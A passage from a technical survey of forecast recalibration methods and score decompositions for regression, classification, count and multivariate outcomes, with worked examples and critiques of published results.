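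Arnold and colleagues offer no significance test for differences in the isotonic terms. The tests in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* apply to single-number forecasts such as means and quantiles. In survey forecasts of inflation, these tests detected significant differences in discrimination between forecasters whose overall scores did not differ significantly. An evaluator of full distributions could apply them to a few quantiles, but this would ignore the rest of the distribution.

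## Removing miscalibration from regression models

The miscalibration term (MCB) is the loss that a forecaster could avoid by relabelling her forecasts. Evaluators usually compute MCB by fitting the corrections to the same outcomes they score. A recalibration method has to learn the corrections from past cases and apply them to new ones, which is harder but gives a result that is easier to trust. The corrected forecast is a function of the original forecast F, and no function of F has a lower expected loss than the ideal recalibrated forecast Q. Any improvement on new cases is therefore a lower bound on MCB, apart from sampling noise.

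### Quantile recalibration

The simplest method for numerical outcomes comes from Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*. It corrects every forecast with the same function R:

1. Run the model on cases with known outcomes, preferably ones it did not train on, and compute each PIT value F(Y).
2. For each level p, find the share of PIT values that are at most p.
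3. Fit a nondecreasing function R(p) to these shares by isotonic regression.
4. Replace each new forecast F(y) with R(F(y)).

Suppose that only 80 of 100 outcomes fell below the model's 95% quantiles. Then R(0.95) = 0.8, and the method relabels the model's 95% quantile as its 80% quantile. With the exact R, the new PIT values are uniform, because

P(R(F(Y)) ≤ u) = P(F(Y) ≤ R⁻¹(u)) = R(R⁻¹(u)) = u.

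For the logarithmic score, one can calculate how much quantile recalibration reduces the expected loss. The corrected density at y is f(y) r(F(y)), where r is the slope of R, so the loss changes by −ln r(F(Y)). Since r is also the density of the PIT values, the expected reduction is ∫ r(p) ln r(p) dp, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the PIT distribution from a uniform one. Quantile recalibration removes exactly the miscalibration that a PIT histogram shows.

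The unfocused forecaster's PIT histogram is flat even though every one of her forecasts is biased, so R(p) = p and the method returns her forecasts unchanged. Her MCB under the CRPS stays at 0.014.

Three other forecasters from the running example gain different amounts. The table gives their expected logarithmic scores, where "full recalibration" means replacing F with Q:

| Forecast | Original | After quantile recalibration | After full recalibration |
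|---|---|---|---|
| N(m, 4), too wide | 1.737 | 1.419 | 1.419 |
| N(m + e, 1), noisy | 1.919 | 1.766 | 1.622 |
| N(−m, 1), sign-reversed | 3.419 | 2.224 | 1.419 |

The first forecaster makes the same mistake every time, so a single function corrects it completely. The noisy forecaster's forecasts become N(m + e, 2). Their width now matches her errors, but she still centers them on the value she sees, m + e, instead of half that value. The sign-reversed forecaster's forecasts become N(−m, 5). Her PIT values are then exactly uniform, but her score is still worse than the climatological forecaster's score of 1.766.

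Quantile recalibration can worsen the expected CRPS even with unlimited data. Suppose half the days are volatile and half are calm. A forecaster correctly issues N(0, 100) on volatile days, but on calm days she issues N(0, 1) when the outcome follows N(0, 4). Overall, too many outcomes land in the tails of her forecasts, so R widens all of them, including the correct ones. Her expected CRPS rises from 3.43 to 3.51 because her forecasts worsen on volatile days by more than they improve on calm days.

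Kuleshov and colleagues state that recalibration makes a quantile worse only if there is too little data or the data have shifted. That is true of the quantile's overall coverage, but this example shows that its loss can increase without either problem, since the CRPS is an average of quantile losses.

They tested the method on eight datasets from the UCI machine learning repository. To measure calibration error, they took about ten levels p and summed the squared differences between each p and the share of PIT values at or below it. Recalibration lowered this error on all eight datasets for a Bayesian neural network, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017, and on six of the eight for Bayesian linear regression. In a simulation of a shop that orders perishable stock, a planner using the recalibrated sales forecasts earned $61,690, compared with $60,894 using the better of two rival methods.

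### A different correction for each forecast

Song, Diethe and colleagues (2019), in *Distribution Calibration for Regression*, aimed for auto-calibration, which they call distribution calibration. This requires a correction that depends on the forecast. But a model rarely issues the same mean and variance twice, so there is usually only one outcome from which to learn each forecast's correction.

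Their solution is to give the correction a simple shape and let it vary smoothly. It acts on the forecast's distribution function, like R above, and has three parameters:

R(q) = 1/(1 + exp(−a ln q + b ln(1 − q) − c)).

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the forecast is unchanged. Larger values of a and b narrow it, smaller values widen it, and c shifts it left or right. A Gaussian process, a flexible method for fitting smooth functions, estimates how a, b and c depend on the forecast's mean and variance. The values for each forecast therefore draw on the outcomes of cases with similar forecasts.

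A simulated example shows how the method of Song and colleagues differs from quantile recalibration. Each outcome followed either the line y = 0.5x or the line y = 0, chosen at random, plus some noise. Ordinary linear regression fitted one line between the two and predicted a normal distribution around it. The PIT values of these forecasts were already close to uniform, so quantile recalibration changed almost nothing. Song and colleagues' method took only the regression's forecasts as input, yet it recovered the two separate peaks where the lines were far apart.

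On real data, the method lowered the mean logarithmic score of linear regression for Boston house prices from 3.04 to about 2.84. Quantile recalibration raised that score to 3.20, and it raised the score of linear regression on five of the six datasets. Quantile recalibration with the exact R could not raise the score, so the increase comes from errors in estimating R. Isotonic regression estimates R as a step function, which gives a jagged density, and the logarithmic score penalizes jagged densities heavily.

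### Recalibration as a second regression

Kuleshov and Deshpande (2022), in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, drop the special shape and treat recalibration as an ordinary prediction problem, with the forecast as the input:

1. Train the model on most of the data and set the rest aside.
2. Run the model on the cases set aside, and summarize each forecast by a few features. These could be its mean and variance, or its quantiles at levels 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9.
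3. Train a second, small model to predict the outcome's distribution from these features by minimizing a proper loss. In their regression experiments this is a neural network that takes the features and a level α, returns the α-quantile, and minimizes the pinball loss averaged over levels.
4. For a new case, run the first model, compute the features, and issue the second model's distribution.

With enough data, this repairs the forecasters that quantile recalibration could not. The second model would learn from the sign-reversed forecasts that when a forecast is centred on −m, the outcome is centred on m. It would learn from the unfocused forecasts which component of the mixture should get more weight, and the expected CRPS would fall from 0.632 to 0.618.

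Kuleshov and Deshpande prove that the new forecasts are calibrated in the long run and score no worse than the old ones. Let F′ be the new forecast, and let Q′ be the distribution of the outcome given F′. The proof assumes that the second model comes within δ of the best possible loss:

E S(F′, Y) ≤ E H(Q) + δ.

Since F′ depends only on F, the earlier split by levels of information applies:

E S(F′, Y) = E d(F′, Q′) + E d(Q′, Q) + E H(Q).

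Putting the two together gives

E d(F′, Q′) + E d(Q′, Q) ≤ δ.

The first term is the MCB of the new forecasts. The second is a grouping loss, the information in F that F′ no longer contains. Neither can be negative, so each is at most δ. Because E H(Q) is at most the original loss E S(F, Y), the new loss exceeds the original by at most δ. If δ shrinks to zero as the number m of cases set aside grows, the miscalibration and this excess, called regret, also shrink to zero.

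The algebra is correct, but the proof needs δ to shrink to zero, or δ = o(1). The paper instead writes δ = o(m), which only requires δ/m to shrink to zero and so allows a bound that grows forever, such as √m. This looks like a slip, because the text describes δ as decreasing, although a decreasing bound may also level off above zero.

More seriously, the second model may not be able to learn Q. Kuleshov and Deshpande argue that it can, because it minimizes the average loss on the cases set aside, which approximates the expected loss, and Q minimizes the expected loss. But if no two forecasts are alike, a fully flexible model minimizes the average loss by putting all its probability on the observed outcome of each case, which is useless for new cases. A rigid model avoids this but may never learn Q. The guarantee therefore holds only for methods that become more flexible at the right rate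 as the number of cases grows. Kernel density estimation, which smooths over nearby cases, can do this when there are few features. For neural networks, Kuleshov and Deshpande rely on experiments.

If the features leave out part of the forecast, the best the second model can do is Q_φ, the distribution of the outcome given the features alone. Its expected loss exceeds that of Q by E d(Q_φ, Q), and more data can't reduce this gap. For example, the ideal forecaster issues N(m, 1). If the variance is the only feature, every case has the same feature value, and the second model learns to issue N(0, 2). This forecast is perfectly calibrated, but DSC falls from 0.347 nats to zero and the expected logarithmic score rises from 1.419 to 1.766. Nine quantiles are a safer choice because they identify a normal forecast completely, although they may miss differences in the far tails of less regular distributions.

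### Tests on eight datasets

Kuleshov and Deshpande compared the three methods on eight UCI datasets and three kinds of model. They used the check score, which is the pinball loss averaged over the levels 0.1 to 0.9. Some of the results were:

| Dataset and model | Original | Quantile recalibration | Song and colleagues | Kuleshov and Deshpande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht, Bayesian linear regression | 2.43 | 2.37 | 1.27 | 0.35 |
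| Bank, Bayesian linear regression | 17.4 | 16.6 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| Wine, Bayesian linear regression | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| CPU, Bayesian neural network | 35.5 | 28.6 | 31.8 | 31.3 |
| Mpg, deep ensemble | 3.55 | 5.20 | 3.93 | 3.53 |

The yacht result is the most striking. The new forecasts used only the old ones, so at least 2.08 of the original 2.43, or 86%, was miscalibration. The mean absolute error also fell, from 6.17 to 0.90. The linear model must therefore have told the cases apart well while predicting the wrong values, probably because the true relationship is strongly curved. A single function R has little effect on such errors because they differ from one forecast to the next.

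For the deep ensemble, which averages five neural networks, quantile recalibration raised the mean absolute error of the fuel consumption (mpg) forecasts from 7.66 to 11.8. Noise may be part of the reason, since the experimenters held out only 15% of each training set for recalibration, up to 500 cases, and the smallest training set had 194 cases.

Kuleshov and Deshpande's results contain exceptions to their claim that their method was never worse than the other two. The largest is on the CPU dataset, where quantile recalibration scored 28.6 and their method scored 31.3. The datasets are small and the models date from 2022 or earlier, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

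### What happens to sharpness

Recalibration often makes forecasts wider. The noisy forecaster issues a variance of 1, which quantile recalibration raises to 2 and full recalibration to 1.5. Either method lowers her loss. For the forecaster who issues N(m, 4), recalibration gives a sharper forecast, N(m, 1). Full recalibration leaves DSC unchanged for both forecasters.

Whether full recalibration raises or lowers the average forecast entropy depends on how overconfident the forecaster was. The entropy rises by her actual loss minus the loss she expected, minus her MCB, according to the earlier equation for forecast entropy. The noisy forecaster expects a loss of 1.419 and gets 1.919, and her MCB is 0.297, so her forecast entropy rises by 0.5 − 0.297 = 0.203. Kuleshov and colleagues warn that their method may make overconfident forecasts less sharp, and Kuleshov and Deshpande say that theirs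 will likely worsen sharpness.

The 2022 paper nonetheless presents its method as a way to maximize sharpness subject to calibration. That holds only in Bröcker's limited sense, which compares Q with other forecasts derived from F. A forecast that uses more of the available features can be sharper than Q and just as well calibrated.

### Learning from similar forecasts

In *Nonparametric Distribution Regression Re-calibration* (February 2026), Jung, Kelen and Benczúr build each new forecast directly from past outcomes, without the three-parameter correction or the neural network. They compare the model's forecast with every forecast in the calibration set and give more weight to the outcomes that followed similar ones. The similarity between two forecasts F and G is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as their CRPS divergence, ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz, grows.

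The weights come from a regularized regression, and some can be negative, so the method replaces them with the nearest set of weights that are nonnegative and add up to 1. The new forecast puts these weights on the past outcomes. In effect, this is a soft version of Murphy's grouping. The user doesn't have to choose bins, but still has to decide how quickly the similarity falls and how strongly to regularize. The method also doesn't assume that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes, so it could correct the sign-reversed forecaster.

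Jung and colleagues tested the new method on eleven datasets with four kinds of model, repeating every combination 20 times. They checked the forecasts with a statistical test that can detect any departure from auto-calibration. Outside the smallest datasets, where it has little power, the test usually rejected the original forecasts and those from quantile recalibration and the method of Song and colleagues, but it rejected the new method's forecasts far less often. Quantile recalibration remained the best at making PIT values uniform.

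The effect on the loss was mixed. The table shows the CRPS as a ratio to that of the same model without recalibration. The last column gives the ratio when the model simply trained on the calibration data as well:

| Dataset and model | New method | Quantile recalibration | No recalibration, more training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval, Bayesian neural network | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Protein, random forest | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
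| Housing, Bayesian neural network | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Yacht, Bayesian neural network | 1.61 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The new method lowered the CRPS in 26 of the 44 combinations of dataset and model, including all eleven with the random forest. It did worst on the smallest datasets, such as the yacht data, which left only about 55 cases for calibration. Using the calibration data for training instead gave a lower CRPS than the new method in 24 of the 44 combinations. So a forecaster with little data may do better to improve her model than to recalibrate it, unless she values calibration for its own sake.

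Jung and colleagues prove that exact recalibration makes a forecast auto-calibrated and preserves its "sharpness". By this they mean the information the forecast contains about the outcome, not how concentrated its distribution is. The proof assumes recalibration with Q itself, so recalibrating with an estimate of Q from a finite calibration set can still lose information.

### Calibration for the outcomes that matter

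Forecasts can be calibrated on the whole but misleading about rare outcomes that a user cares about, such as negative electricity prices. For these users, Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, propose a method that works as follows:

1. Divide the possible outcomes into intervals, for example negative prices and four ranges of nonnegative ones.
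2. For each interval, take only the cases whose outcomes fell in it. Restrict each forecast to the interval, rescale it so that its probabilities there add up to 1, and apply quantile recalibration to the result.
3. Multiply the forecast probabilities of the intervals by constants, one per interval, and rescale them to add up to 1. Choose the constants so that the average forecast probability of each interval equals the frequency with which outcomes fell in it.
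4. Join the pieces into one distribution.

The result is always a valid, continuous distribution function. With exact corrections, it is calibrated within each interval and gives each interval the right probability on average. Every auto-calibrated forecast already has both properties. The third step would change the unfocused forecaster's forecasts, which quantile recalibration leaves unchanged. She gives outcomes below −1.5 too much probability on average, so with an interval boundary at −1.5 the method would reduce that probability.

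Wessel and Allen compared the methods on ten benchmark datasets with five intervals each. On the protein dataset with Bayesian linear regression, the calibration error within intervals was 0.445 for the original forecasts, 0.328 after quantile recalibration, 0.005 with the method of Kuleshov and Deshpande, and 0.0006 with the new method. The new method had the smallest error within intervals on all ten datasets, partly because it was tested on the same intervals it had used to learn its corrections, though the improvement carried over to other intervals. Quantile recalibration usually gave better calibration over all outcomes together.

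Their main application is to hourly electricity prices in Germany in 2019 and 2020, which a neural network predicted a day ahead. Each week they fitted the corrections afresh to the previous 182 days:

| Method | CRPS (euros per MWh) | Calibration error, all prices | Calibration error, negative prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.65 | 0.0009 | 0.0611 |
| Quantile recalibration | 2.67 | 0.0008 | 0.0636 |
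| Kuleshov and Deshpande | 2.78 | 0.0006 | 0.1290 |
| Outcome-conditional | 2.70 | 0.0004 | 0.0051 |

The original forecasts gave negative prices about the right total probability but put them too far below zero. Outcome-conditional recalibration removed most of this error. Yet all the methods raised the CRPS, which exact auto-calibration could not do. In the terms of the 2022 proof, δ was larger than the MCB that Kuleshov and Deshpande's method was meant to remove. This may be because six months of prices is too little data, or because prices changed too much from one period to the next.

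Wessel and Allen consider a slightly higher CRPS acceptable in exchange for better calibration. This is reasonable for someone whose decisions depend on negative prices, but such a user has her own loss function. A CRPS that gives more weight to negative prices would measure more directly whether she benefits from the change.

### Forecasts made in sequence

The methods so far assume that new cases resemble past ones. *Calibeating* offers a guarantee without this assumption. Each day, one forecaster announces a forecast, a second hears it and issues her own, and then the outcome arrives. The second forecaster "calibeats" the first if, in the long run, her mean score is no higher than his refinement. Her mean score is then lower than his by at least his MCB, whatever the sequence of outcomes. According to *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026), earlier guarantees covered the Brier and logarithmic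 scores.

In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) show that calibration under the Brier score carries over to other bounded proper scores. The MCB of any such score is at most a constant times the square root of the Brier score's MCB, so it goes to zero whenever the Brier score's MCB does.

For calibeating it does not, as an example with ten days shows:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
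|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain (1) or dry (0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First forecaster | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second forecaster | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so their scores consist entirely of refinement. The second has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, but a slightly worse spherical score, another proper score, at 0.1757 against 0.1754. The ranking of Anna and Beth, the two calibrated rain forecasters, also depended on the score.

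The second forecaster wastes information on days 3 to 5 by saying 50% although the first forecaster says 20%. It stays dry on all three days. Foster and Hart therefore require her to be calibrated within every group of days that have the same pair of forecasts. They call this complete calibeating and prove that it extends to all bounded proper scores. She can achieve it by running a separate calibration procedure for each forecast the first forecaster uses.

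The simplest form of calibeating is the running average described earlier, which forecasts the frequency of rain on previous days with the same original forecast. For scores that change smoothly with the forecast, in the sense of having a Lipschitz constant of 1, the mean score after t days exceeds the original forecaster's refinement by at most

2K(ln t + 1)/t,

where K is the number of different forecasts he uses. With ten forecasts, the bound is 0.158 after 1,000 days and 0.020 after 10,000.

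The running average can fail under a discontinuous score. Suppose that dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry one, that the original forecast never changes, and that the running average starts at one half. The running average is then exactly one half before each dry day and below one half before each wet day. Someone who bets on rain whenever the running average is at least one half, and on a dry day otherwise, loses every bet. Always betting on rain would lose only half of them.

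Foster and Hart prove their results for outcomes with finitely many possible values. A further problem is that regression models rarely issue the same distribution twice, so K grows as fast as t and the guarantee is empty, for the same reason that Murphy's split is degenerate when all forecasts are distinct. To use the running average for numerical outcomes, a forecaster would have to divide the outcomes into classes and group similar forecasts, and the guarantee would then cover only the information left after grouping.

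## Class labels, counts and vectors

Splitting a mean score into miscalibration (MCB), discrimination (DSC) and uncertainty (UNC) requires a proper score with finite entropy, a distribution Q of the outcome given the forecast (the recalibrated forecast), and a way to estimate Q from a limited record. For class labels, counts and vectors, the first two requirements are rarely a problem, and estimating Q is the hard part. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) proves the three-term identity for arbitrary distributions under mild conditions. With k classes, the entropy of the Brier score is at most 1 − 1/k, and the usual scores for counts and vectors have finite entropy if the outcomes have a finite mean.

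### Calibration for many classes

A forecast for k classes is a list of k probabilities that add up to 1, so any k − 1 of them determine the last. Dividing the range of each of those k − 1 probabilities into ten bins gives up to 10^(k−1) cells. Many of the cells are impossible because their probabilities would add up to more than 1, but about 49,000 remain for ten classes, and about 3 × 10²¹ for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

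Researchers therefore often settle for less than full calibration:

- Full calibration is another name for auto-calibration. After each complete forecast, every class must occur with its stated probability.
- Class-wise calibration considers one class at a time. Among all cases in which class j had a probability of 20%, it must occur 20% of the time, whatever the other probabilities were.
- Confidence calibration considers only the class with the highest probability. When that probability is 80%, the class must be correct 80% of the time.

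Some authors call confidence calibration "top-label calibration". Others use that name for a stricter version that also groups cases by the predicted class.

The following forecasts, part of a larger example from Resin and colleagues, are equally common:

| Forecast (cat, dog, bird) | Actual frequencies |
|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |

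The top class is correct 60% of the time after each forecast, so confidence calibration holds, even in its stricter version. Class-wise calibration holds too. For example, the second and third forecasts both give cats a probability of 20%, and cats follow them 10% and 30% of the time, an average of 20%. But no forecast gives the right probabilities for all the classes. The first gives dogs and birds the same probability, although dogs follow it three times as often as birds.

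Errors outside the top class can matter a great deal. Gruber and Buettner give the example of an aggressive cancer, which may call for action even when it isn't the most likely diagnosis. Confidence calibration also doesn't guarantee that the top class is actually the most common. If a forecaster always gives three classes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and their true frequencies are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, her confidence is exactly right but the second class is more common. Resin and colleagues therefore propose modal calibration as a complement. It requires the predicted class to be the most frequent one among the cases where the forecaster predicts it. A table of predicted against actual classes is enough to check this, whereas checking class-wise calibration requires a reliability diagram for every class.

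Numbering the classes and using a PIT histogram doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the numbering. The rainfall forecasts for town A had uniform PIT values, but the values are no longer uniform if one swaps the labels "middle" and "high".

### Splitting the Brier score class by class

The Brier score for several classes is a sum of yes-or-no Brier scores, one per class. The simplest split applies Murphy's method to each class and adds up the terms. As with threshold calibration, the resulting MCB can be smaller than the full one, and DSC is then smaller by the same amount. For the cat, dog and bird forecasts, the two splits are:

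| Split | MCB | DSC | UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class by class | 0 | 0.107 | 0.667 | 0.560 |
| Full | 0.020 | 0.127 | 0.667 | 0.560 |

The class-by-class terms still help show which class has a problem. If a photograph can have several labels, one can also split the score separately for each photograph, as Prati and Johari do. The total is the same, but the terms generally differ. If all the probabilities for one photograph are distinct, its split is degenerate.

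Resin's study of image classifiers, mentioned earlier, shows how much the choice of split can matter. The method that harmed the forecasts was a form of histogram binning, which replaces each class probability with the observed frequency in its bin. In 2022, Gupta and Ramdas had recommended using it without rescaling the new probabilities, because this gave a much lower class-by-class calibration error. The table compares the class-by-class split with a second one, which rescales the recalibrated probabilities before scoring them. The results are averages for CIFAR-10, the set of photographs in ten classes, in the same unit as before, and UNC is 9:

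| Method | Brier score | MCB, class by class | DSC, class by class | MCB, rescaled split | DSC, rescaled split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.781 | 0.063 | 8.282 | 0.059 | 8.279 |
| Binning, not rescaled | 1.832 | 0.009 | 7.177 | 0.604 | 7.772 |
| Binning, rescaled | 1.237 | 0.070 | 7.833 | 0.080 | 7.842 |
| Smoothed isotonic, rescaled | 0.764 | 0.047 | 8.283 | 0.044 | 8.280 |

Of the 0.595 that skipping the rescaling added to the score, the second split attributes 0.524 to miscalibration, while the class-by-class split attributes none.

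On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, binning did even more damage, lowering accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3%. Isotonic regression lowered it only to 77.0%. The best scores on both datasets came from a smoothed isotonic regression, which replaces the steps of the fitted curve with sloping lines so that it doesn't map different forecasts to the same value.

Resin describes the second split as measuring departures from full calibration, but the split can miss some of them. In the cat, dog and bird example, class-by-class recalibration changes nothing and the probabilities already add up to 1, so with enough data the second split would give an MCB of zero instead of 0.020.

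### Confidence that is calibrated but uninformative

*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2025) shows that confidence calibration is easy to achieve without improving a forecast. If a classifier is right 85% of the time, one can replace its top probability with 85% for every image. Chidambaram and Ge divide the other 15% equally among the remaining classes. The classifier still predicts the same classes, so its accuracy doesn't change, and its confidence is now perfectly calibrated.

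They tried this on a vision transformer, a kind of neural network for images. They used 10,000 ImageNet photographs for recalibration and 40,000 for testing:

| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.227 | 0.654 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.568 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.8% | 0.045 | 0.241 | infinite |
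| Histogram binning | 82.0% | 0.051 | 0.272 | infinite |
| Constant confidence | 85.1% | 0.002 | 0.275 | 1.447 |

Temperature scaling divides the network's raw class scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Isotonic regression and histogram binning have infinite logarithmic scores because they can give a class zero probability. The constant confidence has by far the smallest calibration error but the worst Brier score. It would rank first in a paper that reported only accuracy and calibration error. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report or emphasise only these.

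Their calibration-sharpness diagram is meant to expose such cases. Like a reliability diagram, it plots accuracy against confidence, but it adds a band around the curve and a second curve showing how common each confidence level is. Under the Brier score, the width of the band at confidence p is the mean score of the complete forecasts with that confidence, minus the squared gap between their accuracy and p. In the vision transformer's diagrams, the constant confidence appears as a single level with a very wide band. Histogram binning looked badly calibrated at confidences around 0.2 in an ordinary reliability diagram, but the new diagram showed that hardly any forecasts were there.

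Chidambaram and Ge call the width of the band the "sharpness gap". It depends on outcomes, so it is closer to refinement than to sharpness as used here. It also includes any miscalibration that the confidence check misses. For the cat, dog and bird forecasts the width is 0.56, of which 0.02 is miscalibration.

They also warn against scoring only whether the top class was correct. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, and a forecaster always gives one wrong class a probability slightly above 1/1000 and every other class slightly less. Her Brier score for the event "the top class is correct" is about 0.000001, which looks excellent, but the Brier score of her complete forecast is 0.999.

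### Bounds on full miscalibration

Gruber and Buettner prove that an evaluator can measure a change in the full MCB without estimating Q, provided the recalibration never turns two different forecasts into the same one. Such a recalibration groups the cases as before, so the refinement stays the same and the change in the mean score equals the change in MCB. Temperature scaling meets this condition. It lowered the vision transformer's Brier score from 0.2273 to 0.2195, so it removed about 0.0078 of full miscalibration, apart from sampling noise. Binning doesn't meet the condition, because it merges forecasts.

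The amount of miscalibration is harder to estimate than the change. Gruber and Buettner point out that in general it has no unbiased estimator, but it can be bounded. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the squared confidence error never exceeds the full MCB of the Brier score. The original forecasts had an average confidence gap of 0.0942, so their full MCB is at least 0.0942² = 0.0089. Gruber and Buettner's upper bound is the mean score minus the lowest entropy that any distribution can have. For the Brier score this entropy is zero, so the upper bound is the score itself, 0.2273. Miscalibration could therefore account for between 4% and 100% of the vision transformer's Brier score.

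### Counts

Counts, such as the number of claims on an insurance policy, are ordered numbers, so the earlier methods for splitting the CRPS apply directly. The integral over thresholds becomes a sum of Brier scores for the events "at most 0", "at most 1" and so on. The isotonic method of Arnold and colleagues suits Poisson forecasts, the most common distributions for counts, because any two of them are ordered. The one with the lower mean gives at least as much probability to counts at or below every threshold. Normal forecasts with different variances are not ordered in this way, and more flexible count distributions may not be either, because their cumulative distribution functions can cross.

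PIT values for counts aren't uniform, even when the forecast is ideal. Suppose the outcomes follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1 and the forecaster issues exactly that distribution. Her distribution function is F(0) = 0.368, F(1) = 0.736, F(2) = 0.920 and so on. The PIT value F(Y) can take only these values, so it can't be uniform. The evaluator can correct this with the randomisation described earlier for dry days. For a count of 1, the evaluator draws a number between 0.368 and 0.736. The resulting values are uniform, but two evaluators with the same data will get slightly different histograms.

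In 2024, Yang proposed double PIT calibration, which needs no random draws. Since F(Y) isn't uniform, the evaluator works out the distribution H that it would have if every forecast were correct. The forecasts are double PIT calibrated if F(Y) has the distribution H. When F(Y) varies continuously, as it does if the Poisson mean varies continuously from case to case, this means checking that H(F(Y)) is uniform. The name comes from applying the transform twice.

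For discrete outcomes, Resin and colleagues show that double PIT calibration neither implies the weaker notions in the earlier hierarchy nor follows from them. The three rainfall forecasts illustrate both directions. Take town A again and add a town C, where the frequencies of low, middle and high rainfall are:

| Forecast (low, middle, high) | Frequencies in town C |
|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 |
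| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.75, 0 |

Under the first forecast, F(Y) is 0.5 after low rainfall, 0.75 after middle rainfall and 1 after high rainfall. Treating the other forecasts in the same way gives the distribution of F(Y) over all days:

| Value of F(Y) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the forecasts were correct | 16.7% | 25% | 25% | 33.3% |
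| Town A | 16.7% | 20% | 30% | 33.3% |
| Town C | 16.7% | 25% | 25% | 33.3% |

The forecasts for town A pass the randomised PIT check but are not double PIT calibrated. Those for town C are double PIT calibrated, although low rainfall never follows the forecast that gives it a 50% chance. They fail every other notion of calibration in the hierarchy, even marginal calibration, because low rainfall occurs on a sixth of all days while the forecasts give it an average probability of a third. Resin and colleagues suggest that the two checks could complement each other for discrete outcomes. The two checks are equivalent for continuous forecasts, and both are equivalent to auto-calibration for yes-or-no events.

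### Vectors

A forecaster may need the joint distribution of several numbers, such as the wind speeds at ten sites. The energy score extends the CRPS to this case:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast and ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance. This is the earlier formula for the CRPS with distances in place of absolute differences, so the entropy is again half the expected distance between two draws.

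Suppose two neighbouring towns are always both wet or both dry, equally often. With wet coded as 1 and dry as 0, the outcome is (1, 1) or (0, 0). A forecaster always gives each of the four combinations a probability of ¼. Her probability of rain is correct for each town separately, but her expected energy score is 0.427, against 0.354 for the correct joint distribution. Her forecast never changes, so DSC is zero and her score decomposes as 0.073 − 0 + 0.354. The MCB of 0.073 comes entirely from treating the towns as independent.

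That split is easy because there is only one forecast. When forecasts vary, the evaluator has to estimate a joint distribution for each of them, and isotonic recalibration helps little because vectors have no natural order. For example, a day with 20 degrees and no rain is neither clearly lower nor clearly higher than one with 15 degrees and 5 millimetres. Calling a vector lower only if it is lower in every coordinate leaves most pairs unordered. If forecasts differ only in their centres, and the ten coordinates of the centres vary independently, one pair in 512 is ordered. With so few restrictions on the recalibration, the split would be nearly degenerate.

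The PIT doesn't carry over to vectors either. If two outcomes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, their joint distribution function at the observed point is the product of the two values. Even with a perfect forecast, this product is below 0.25 about 60% of the time, rather than 25%, as it would be if the PIT were uniform.

### Pre-rank functions

Evaluators get around this with a pre-rank function, which reduces a vector to a single number. They compute the number for the outcome and for many draws from the forecast, then record the share of draws whose number is no larger than the outcome's. If the forecasts are auto-calibrated, these shares are uniformly distributed, apart from the effects of ties and of using finitely many draws. Each pre-rank function tests a different aspect of the forecast. The function may return one coordinate, the average or variance of the coordinates,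 a measure of how much neighbouring coordinates differ, or the forecast's density at the vector.

In the two-town example, the forecast passes if the pre-rank is a single coordinate but fails if it is the average, because the forecast gives probability ½ to an average of exactly ½, which never occurs.

In *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization*, Laajil, Zhalieva and colleagues (2026) use pre-ranks to train models as well as to check them afterwards. They add a penalty to the logarithmic score that grows as the shares become less uniform. They also introduce a pre-rank that projects the vector onto the directions in which the forecast varies most.

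In their simulations with misspecified normal forecasts, the new pre-rank detected every error they tried, in means, variances and correlations. They conclude that it finds errors that existing pre-ranks miss. That seems too strong, because each error also showed up under at least one existing pre-rank, though the new one has the advantage of detecting them all.

They then trained models on 18 real datasets with 2 to 16 outputs. The penalty lowered the calibration error for the pre-rank in use. On a dataset of taxi trips, for example, the error fell from 0.094 to between 0.021 and 0.025, depending on the pre-rank. The logarithmic and energy scores did not get systematically worse.

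They did not get much better either. In the three-term identity, UNC depends only on the outcomes, so if the score stays the same, any fall in the full MCB must come with an equal fall in DSC. Either the penalty reduced discrimination somewhat, or the miscalibration it removed was only a small part of the loss. Laajil and colleagues don't split the scores, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

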